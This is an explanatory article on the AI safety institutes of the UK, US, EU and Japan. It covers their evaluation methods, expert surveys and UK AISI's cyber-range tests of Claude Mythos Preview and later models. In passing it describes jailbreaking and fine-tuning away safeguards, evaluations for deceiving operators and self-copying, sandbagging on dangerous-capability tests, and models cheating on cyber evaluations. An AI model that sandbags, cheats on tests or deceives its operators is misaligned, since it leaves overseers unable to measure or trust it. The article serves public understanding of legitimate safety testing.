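# How governments test advanced AI models: the AI safety institutes of the UK, the US, the EU and Japan

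## What a safety evaluation is and what a safety institute does

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it does dangerous things that nobody asked for, and how hard it is to get past the protections its developer has built in. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models. Since November 2023 governments have run them too, through state bodies with technical staff. The UK, the US, the EU and Japan each have one. These bodies are generally known as AI safety institutes, though of the four, only Japan's now has "safety" in its name.

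The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, but they still have to choose among them. The UK AI Safety Institute said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It selected models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power was used to train them and how accessible they would be.

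When the British government founded its institute, it explained why a state should test models that companies already test. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It added that only governments can test for certain national-security risks, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Judging whether a chatbot gives useful advice on a nerve agent, for example, requires knowing what useful advice would be.

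### What evaluators test

Most of the work is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do rather than how it usually behaves. For misuse, the UK institute concentrates on chemical and biological capabilities and on attacks against computer systems, where the harm could be very large. A high score in chemistry does not by itself establish a risk. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), describes a step called risk modelling, in which staff trace the path from a measurable skill, such as writing code, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Staff then design the test around that path. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should be ones a beginner would write, and evaluators can take them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. Since nobody can safely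 test whether a model helps to cause mass harm, evaluators also use harmless stand-in tasks and have to show that these measure the right thing.

Evaluators separately test a model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks that stop users from getting dangerous help from it. They do this by attacking the safeguards, for example with specially worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or with extra training that gradually removes the refusals.

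Safety evaluations also examine what a model does when no human directs each step. Developers increasingly build agents, which are models that software connects to tools such as a web browser and leaves to pursue a goal over many actions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted its institute to look for signs that people could lose control of such systems, including deceiving human operators, making copies of themselves and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The department referred to tendencies as well as abilities. A model that can deceive its operators may never do so, and evaluators can only find out whether it tends to by watching what it does when it has the chance.

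The first British agenda also covered effects on society, such as biased career advice, but that part has shrunk. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### Methods, from cheap to costly

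The cheapest method is an automated question set. The model answers questions on a subject such as microbiology, and a second language model grades the open-ended answers against a marking scheme written by domain experts. Evaluators calibrate this automatic grader against human experts. The UK AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims based on such tests alone, because they do not reflect how people use the models.

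Agent evaluations come closer to real tasks. A common format in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system for the model to find. Scoring is simple because evaluators only need to check whether the model returns the flag. Challenges range from small exercises to long attacks with many steps.

In red teaming, human experts test the model over an extended period. Some work through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime. Others start from a broad goal ("make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. The work is slow, and experts usually try each scenario only once.

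The most demanding method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. It comes closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. It also takes the longest, and the tasks have to be harmless but still provide some evidence about how people would do on harmful ones.

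The UK institute has outlined how to combine these methods under time pressure. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, staff spend one or two weeks testing by hand and, in serious cases, several weeks on full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study. The institute calls this its ideal end state, but acknowledges that it does not know how often the automated tests miss something, and that a miss at that stage would prevent the more intensive tests from starting.

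### When they test, and with what access

Testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation, lets the developer fix problems that the evaluators find before the model is in use. But time can be short, because the company may be about to launch. The UK institute therefore prepares nearly everything in advance, including the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, so that its staff only have to run the experiments once the model arrives.

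Test results from before release also go out of date. The developer may add web search or let customers train the model further. Outsiders may publish better agent software or a new way to get around safeguards, which makes even an unchanged model more capable in practice. Institutes therefore test again after release, and broader post-deployment monitoring also includes incident reports. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so later testing can still inform people but cannot lead to a recall.

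Evaluators can also start earlier, inside the company, before it begins preparing a release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model still in training overtakes the best existing ones. It has also considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the company will release, though it acknowledges that nobody has yet defined how similar a proxy must be. Early testing also matters because a company's staff can use a model long before the public sees it.

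How much evaluators can learn from these tests depends on their access to the model. At the lowest level, called black-box access, they use the public version as a customer would, sending in text and reading the output. At the next level, the developer supplies a version without safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's parameters and the computations that lead to an answer.

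The UK institute asks developers for the helpful-only version of a model as well as the one they intend to release. Evaluators can use the helpful-only version to estimate what a user could do if the safeguards failed, and the release version to estimate what the safeguards hold back. The institute also asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It wants to talk to the company's engineers and see the company's own test results, but it does not ask for access to the model's internals.

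To protect confidentiality, the institute assigns code names to the companies and to each testing exercise. In return, it seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the evaluators' queries, because a company that knew the questions could, even unintentionally, produce a model that does well on them.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

What a government would like to know is the most that a determined user could get out of a model. Call this C: the best score anyone could reach on a task with the best possible prompts, tools and computing budget. Evaluators never observe C. They try a limited number of set-ups and record the scores R₁ to Rₙ, and since none of those set-ups can beat the best one,

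max(R₁, …, Rₙ) ≤ C.

The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. Finding the flag shows that the model can do it. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools, and the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

Elicitation is the effort to raise the floor. Evaluators rewrite prompts and adjust settings such as the randomness of the outputs. They fine-tune the model on similar tasks, or break its safeguards so that a refusal is not mistaken for inability. They also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back its errors and lets it try again. Several of these methods need the deeper kinds of access. An evaluator with only the public version may record a refusal without learning whether the model has the skill. Even with good access,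 the UK AI Security Institute says it is a long way from being able to claim that it comes close to what a well-motivated attacker would achieve. It also mentions the concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests.

The inequality holds only if the scores are sound. Evaluators can overstate what the model can do if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the UK institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. An automatic grader can also mark a wrong answer as correct.

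Evaluators can learn more from a failed task by giving partial credit. If a model reaches six of a task's ten milestones and its predecessor reached two, evaluators learn a good deal about what the next model may do.

The same asymmetry applies to safeguards. A successful jailbreak proves that they can be broken, but failing to find one in a week of testing doesn't prove that they are secure. This is why the UK AI Safety Institute has never offered certificates. It wrote in 2024 that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it describes its work as a secondary check that can give early warning.

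### Four roles for a state body

A government that wants models tested can give a public body several jobs, separately or together. A tester runs evaluations itself. A standards writer tells others how to run them, through guidelines, benchmarks and technical norms. An adviser reports to ministers and officials, who decide whether to act. A regulator can order a company to hand over information or give access to a model, and can punish a refusal. A tester without a regulator's powers can get access to an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

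*AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes three functions that such institutes could fulfil: evaluating AI systems, conducting foundational research and facilitating the exchange of information. The essay gives its authors' views, not the OECD's official position. Its list closely follows the one the British government drew up for its own institute in 2023. Evaluation is the tester's job, and exchanging information is much of the adviser's. Research supports both jobs because the methods are still new. The list does not include compulsion, so the essay treats the EU's office as a special case, a regulator that also does an institute's work.

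### Bletchley and the four bodies

The British and American institutes both go back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

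The UK launched its institute on the second day of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary government team. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. It tests models and gives advice, but the founding paper states that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. It still obtains unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers.

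The US government announced its AI Safety Institute at the same summit (NIST, 2023). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It tests models and helps to write standards, both on a voluntary basis. Its tasks include making agreements with developers, conducting unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing rival countries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

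The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, in the directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, which the Office helps to enforce. The decision makes the Office responsible for developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, and for investigating possible breaches of the rules. The Office is the only regulator among the four institutes, with powers to demand information and impose penalties.

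Japan's AI Safety Institute opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). It has kept its original name. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set it up jointly, and it takes its policy direction from the Cabinet Office and the ministries involved. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes its role as assisting the government by researching AI safety, examining evaluation methods and developing standards, so it mainly advises and writes standards.

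## Why experts rank evaluation among the first tasks of AI governance

Specialists wanted this kind of testing before governments began it. In spring 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked people who work on AI risk what the leading AI companies should do. Almost all wanted the companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Surveys in 2024 and 2025 also put evaluation near the top. However, none of these surveys asked what governments should do first, so the exact questions matter.

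### Three surveys of experts

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to take a survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), and 51 responded. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the paper uses "AGI labs" to mean companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The researchers asked the experts to rate 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should ...", 20 of them optional, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

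Three of the statements describe most of what a safety institute now does or checks. According to them, a company should assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it, evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities such as potential for misuse or manipulation, and commission external audits before deployment. For each statement, 50 of the 51 experts agreed. The table also shows the results for two practices that involve the state.

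| What AI companies should do | Agree (somewhat or strongly) | Strongly agree | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98.0% | 92.2% | 1.90 |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 1.88 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98.0% | 84.3% | 1.80 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 37.3% | 1.06 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 72.5% | 25.5% | 0.90 |

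These numbers are high, but so was agreement throughout the survey. The average practice won 85.2% agreement, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording helped, because nobody had to say how a practice would work or what it would cost. Strength of agreement is more informative than the 98% figure, and the three testing practices also ranked highest on that measure, with risk assessment first.

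For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 people whether 27 measures would work against four kinds of harm mentioned in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They received 76 complete answers, from specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and CBRN risks. Respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

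Each measure therefore has four agreement figures, one for each kind of harm. Uuk and colleagues single out three measures that combined high agreement on all four with frequent selection when the experts listed the ten measures they preferred:

- Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information: 70% to 91%.
- Risk assessments before deployment: 70% to 86%.
- Third-party model audits before deployment: 62% to 87%.

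Even for the harm where experts had least faith in audits, 62% thought that audits would effectively reduce the risk. Like the three measures, whistleblower protections (66% to 75%) and outside assessment of how companies test for dangerous capabilities (63% to 83%) had agreement above 60% on every harm. When the experts each listed the ten measures that they thought would do most in combination, more than 40% included each of the three. Someone who picked ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37% of the time, so a share just over 40% would be only weak evidence of support. Almost two thirds of the experts chose third-party audits, which is well above the share expected by chance.

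The 2025 survey was about research money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a study led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated the areas they knew about. Each area got two ratings from 1 to 5. Importance measures agreement that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability measures agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

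promise = mean importance × mean tractability, with a maximum of 5 × 5 = 25.

Evaluations of CBRN capabilities ranked second overall, with a score of 20.22 (an average importance of 4.67 multiplied by an average tractability of 4.33). But only three people rated the area. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, the score would have been 18.78 and the area would have ranked fifth.

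An area's exact place in this ranking therefore means little, but the overall pattern is harder to dismiss. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, six of the top ten areas concern the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. One of the six, the detection of capabilities that earlier tests had missed, received 16 ratings, the most of any area, and the experts agreed about it more closely than about almost any other. Forecasting which new capabilities will appear as models grow came first, evaluations of deception and related behaviour third, and evaluations of cyber capabilities fifth.

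Multiplying the scores favours work where modest sums can achieve a lot. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance, the same as evaluations of deception and slightly more than CBRN evaluations, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it finished 44th. Evaluation did well partly because the experts thought $10 million would produce real progress. That matters to a government with a small budget, but it doesn't make evaluation more important than security.

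### What the 2026 exercises add

The surveys of 2023 and 2024 are now dated. No safety institute existed when Schuett and colleagues sent out their questions, and the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in mind. Expert exercises published in 2026 are larger, but they mostly deal with other questions.

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026), ranks risks using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers. The 272 panellists rated 24 risks for probability and severity, and judged who is most vulnerable and who is responsible for dealing with the risks. They looked five years ahead and answered anonymously, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management.

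TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on current trajectories. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The $100 billion threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths, so the 10% figure shouldn't be read as the chance of a million deaths.

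The panel also rated how severe each risk would be if things went on as they are and if "pragmatic mitigations" were in place. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* shows the two sets of ratings side by side, so readers can see where the experts expect mitigation to help, but not how much of the improvement would come from testing models. If the panel is roughly right, finding dangerous capabilities early is worth a lot. But the Delphi study doesn't show whether the next pound or dollar should go to testing rather than, say, better security at the companies.

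Two other documents from 2026 carry the authority of many researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK government, reviews the evidence on AI capabilities, risks and risk management. It does not rank policies because it treats policy recommendations as outside its scope, according to a summary by the AI Governance Tracker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws together research proposals from the Safety Report and similar frameworks. Its editors revised the text over several rounds of comments until it expressed points of broad consensus, so it shows what a large group could accept, not necessarily what its members would put first. O'Brien and colleagues said that neither document's 2025 edition tried to rank research directions.

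For the relative standing of evaluation among other measures, then, the surveys of 2023 to 2025 remain the main evidence.

### Reasons for measuring first

Schuett and colleagues didn't ask their experts why they agreed. Uuk and colleagues collected about 120 pages of reasons, and a recurring one was distrust of companies that judge their own products. Several experts warned that a company's internal risk assessment could be biased because the company wants to release the model. They expected outside auditors to be less partial and to find risks the company had overlooked.

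The British government made a similar argument when it founded its institute, saying that nobody outside the companies could verify their results. The surveys add detail about the incentives. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can gain by understating what its model can do if that helps it meet a regulatory standard. Participants at a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey added that a company that identifies and discloses a risk may be producing evidence for a future lawsuit against itself. Both incentives give a company reason not to test too thoroughly. A public tester has no product to sell and no such lawsuit to fear, although one that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

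Another argument for doing evaluation early is that other rules depend on it. Companies can't follow several of the practices in the 2023 survey until someone has measured their models' capabilities. These practices include stopping development of a model if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" (92.2% of respondents agreed), accepting more outside scrutiny as capabilities rise (94.1%), and matching information security to capabilities (88.2%). The intolerable risk thresholds described by Uuk and colleagues also require measurement, because a standards body or regulator sets limits and the company halts development or deployment when a model crosses them. Between 51% and 78% of their experts thought that these thresholds would work, depending on the harm.

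Audits and liability depend on measurements too. An auditor needs a test to apply, and participants in the 2023 workshop named the lack of suitable criteria for audits and capability evaluations as one of the main obstacles to best practice. Some of Uuk and colleagues' experts wanted AI vendors to pay for the damage their systems cause. To decide whether a vendor had been careless, a court would want to know what tests the vendor had run before release and what the results were.

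Thresholds, audits and much of liability depend on evaluation, but not every governance measure does. Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which also did well in the 2024 survey, don't need a capability test. A regulator can also apply the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk without testing anything, because it counts a general-purpose model as posing such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, meaning basic steps of arithmetic. The regulator can use that threshold to decide which models to look at, but not to find out what they can do.

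The remaining reason is that a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and fewer options remain as a model moves from training to internal use and then to release. O'Brien and colleagues see this concern behind their results. They interpret eight of the top ten research areas as being about how to avoid being caught unprepared by a sudden advance in harmful capabilities.

The earliest risk assessments rely on the weakest methods. In the 2023 survey, 94.1% of experts wanted companies to assess risks before training a powerful model. A year later, several of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' study doubted that anyone could do this well, because forecasts of a model's abilities are still poor. That may help explain why forecasting came first in the IAPS ranking. Experts also showed weaker support for assessing risks between training and release. Of the 36 who answered an optional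 question in 2023, 77.8% agreed that companies should treat internal use of a model much like external release, with its own risk assessment, but only 27.8% agreed strongly. A government that tests a model only just before release will miss anything that happens while the company is using it internally.

It also has to be clear who acts on the warning. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was still an open question what a company should do when it finds a dangerous capability. Experts at AI companies supported pausing development in that case less strongly than academics did (a mean of 1.36 against 1.91), though with so few respondents the difference could be due to chance.

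### Objections

The reliability of the surveys depends first on who answered them. About half of the respondents in 2023 worked at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably invited more people they knew, and that their list favoured people with a record in AGI safety and governance over, for example, safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power. Company staff agreed with the 50 practices more than academics or civil society did, so they did not lower overall support. The greater concern is that respondents shared an outlook, as people who had already chosen to work on these risks.

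The 2024 sample is skewed in a similar direction. Industry made up 17.2% of the people whom Uuk and colleagues approached but only 7.9% of those who answered, and another 29 people began the long questionnaire without finishing it. The problem is more serious in the IAPS survey, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited largely among people whose publications they had listed as examples for each research area. The people who rated CBRN evaluations may well work on them. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether experts favoured their own field.

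The three surveys are also not independent of one another. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-authored those of 2023 and 2024, Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 list, and O'Brien and colleagues modelled their method partly on the 2023 survey. Their agreement is still evidence, since the questions and most of the invitees differed, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups.

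A second problem is that people can agree with a practice without thinking it urgent. In 2023, experts could endorse all 50 statements, and seven practices tied at 98%, including internal review of research before publication, which hardly anyone would call a first task of AI governance. In the 2024 exercise, experts had to pick their top ten from 27 measures. Audits still did well, but ten picks leave room for measures that an expert doesn't consider urgent. Uuk and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as endorsements, because their experts judged whether a measure would reduce a risk if companies carried it out well, without weighing its cost. The IAPS survey comes closest to a real ranking because its respondents estimated what a fixed sum would achieve. However, it deliberately excludes governance, so it compares evaluation only with other technical research, not with laws,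 inspections or reporting duties.

The surveys provide even less evidence on whether the state should do the testing. In the 2023 wording, companies evaluate their models and commission the audits. Almost all the experts (96.1%) agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to other AI companies. Fewer (72.5%) agreed that companies should notify a state body before deploying a powerful model, and only a quarter agreed strongly. Company staff gave advance notice a mean score of 0.55, compared with 1.45 among academics, but the difference was again not statistically significant. Vague wording may explain some of the reluctance. Schuett and colleagues did not specify which state body they meant, and in spring 2023 there was no obvious candidate. They suspected that leaving this open lowered support for registering training runs.

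The 2024 survey offers more support for public testers. It defines a third-party audit as one carried out by a government or an independent body, with the ability to fine-tune the model or other suitable technical access. When Uuk and colleagues invited further ideas, one suggestion was to give government evaluators white-box access, and another was to create a safety research organisation run by the government and funded by the companies. But nobody asked the experts to choose between a public auditor and a private one. They stressed that auditors must be independent and competent. A private firm hired by the developer has an incentive to please its client. A public body avoids that conflict, but it has to find specialists and persuade or compel companies to let them in. Since the survey results don't settle the choice, the case for a state tester has to rest on the arguments about incentives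 and secret knowledge.

The last objection is that evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe, because a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. One respondent to the IAPS survey added that researchers may be able to detect capabilities they already suspect, but that unexpected ones could be much harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss sandbagging, where a model underperforms in a test of dangerous capabilities, either because someone built it to or because it developed the tendency in training. If officials treat a test that finds no danger as proof of safety, testing could leave them worse informed than if they had admitted they didn't know.

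That is a good reason not to treat a passed evaluation as a licence, but evaluations that miss some dangers are still useful if they sometimes give warning in time and someone responds. They will also work better for some dangers than for others. Several experts in the study by Uuk and colleagues thought assessment before deployment was feasible for risks such as CBRN, where evaluators know roughly which skills to look for. Others doubted that audits would catch bias or harms that build up slowly. Incident reports and whistleblowers have an advantage for those harms because they don't depend on anyone having thought of the right test beforehand.

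## How the UK institute tests a model: Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

By February 2024, three months after its launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models before release. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test advanced models together and to share access, research and experts. AISI's publications from that year include two joint pre-deployment evaluations, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (published on 19 November) and one of OpenAI's o1 (published on 18 December). In spring 2024 the best models could still barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks.

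On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered dangerous. The company also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The research organisation Epoch AI examined the dispute in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI had tested the model before deployment and published its results within two weeks of the announcement.

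### Short tasks and the time horizon

AISI began its cyber tests in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges. Its suite now has 96 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It uses 70 of them to compare models with older ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these 70 by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten.

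Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

A score of 73% on hard tasks is difficult to compare with, say, 50% on easier ones. AISI therefore also calculates a time horizon, which it explained in May 2026 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Staff first assign each task the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures they then estimate p(t), the probability that it completes a task that takes an expert time t. The 80% time horizon is the task length h at which

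p(h) = 0.8.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the time horizon h was 16 minutes. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble those in the suite, and only if the model stays within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

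To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

2^(m/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested that spring, did much better than either rate implied.

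Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes just under five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. But Mythos Preview appeared little more than half a year after Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models represent a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

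The suite can't settle that, because the best models can solve nearly all of its tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and if a model never fails at the long tasks, AISI can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and solved the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

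The limit also keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what the new ones can do, because they benefit most from a larger budget. In a separate study in 2026, AISI found that raising such limits even changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The doubling time therefore describes models working under one limit, which an attacker doesn't have to follow.

Under those conditions, the February estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates 4.2 months using figures from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering. The long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence, because there are only six and few of their times come from timing people.

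### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines, whereas short tasks test the necessary skills one at a time. AISI anticipated this problem. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk summarised by the research organisation FAR.AI, described how the institute moved from adapting public capture-the-flag challenges to building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and they barely represented the monitoring that defenders use.

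AISI used two ranges for Mythos Preview. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to find a route that the designers built in. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the limit used to estimate the time horizon.

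In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version, which did better. Developers give such access voluntarily, and Britain has since lost it for some new American models. The table shows the results on The Last Ones, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from each count.

| Model | Results published | Complete solves | 95% interval for the solve rate |
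|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. If a model's true solve rate were only 7%, it would solve the range three or more times out of ten in roughly one experiment in forty. If the true rate were 65%, it would solve the range three times or fewer about equally rarely. The interval includes the rates between these two limits because any rate outside them would make the observed result even more unusual.

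The intervals for three and six solves overlap heavily, and a direct comparison also shows that the difference could be due to chance. The two versions of Mythos Preview together solved The Last Ones nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance would split those nine solves with a gap of three or more 37% of the time. So these runs don't establish that the newer version was better at the range than the older one or GPT-5.5. The results are consistent with the sceptics' point, reported by Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe.

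AISI would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. It estimates that a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600. A newer model may cost more, but more runs seem worth the money for a comparison that informs national policy.

Other results point to progress. The newer version solved the Cooling Tower range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Over ten attempts, the average number of steps is more informative than the number of solves because it distinguishes a run that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with a later version of the same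 model, so testing only when a company announces a new model could miss these changes.

The uncertainty is about how reliably the models succeed, since a single genuine solve shows that a model can carry out the whole attack. Reliability hardly matters for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, because four attempts at a 30% solve rate give a 76% chance of at least one success, and four at 60% give 97%. Reliability matters much more in a defended network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

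AISI pointed out that neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The April version's failure on Cooling Tower also showed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

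More attempts would not have fixed this, because they would only have measured more precisely how a model does on the same two networks. A model may also have cheated to get its result. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planted route

AISI then built harder ranges. It worked on the hardest, "Zero Energy", for five months and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models released that year solved it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of whether models can find their own way through a company network whose designers did not plant a route.

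The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range has separate corporate, management and research domains, and its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The model starts without login details. AISI gives it only an objective, which is to recover the research domain administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

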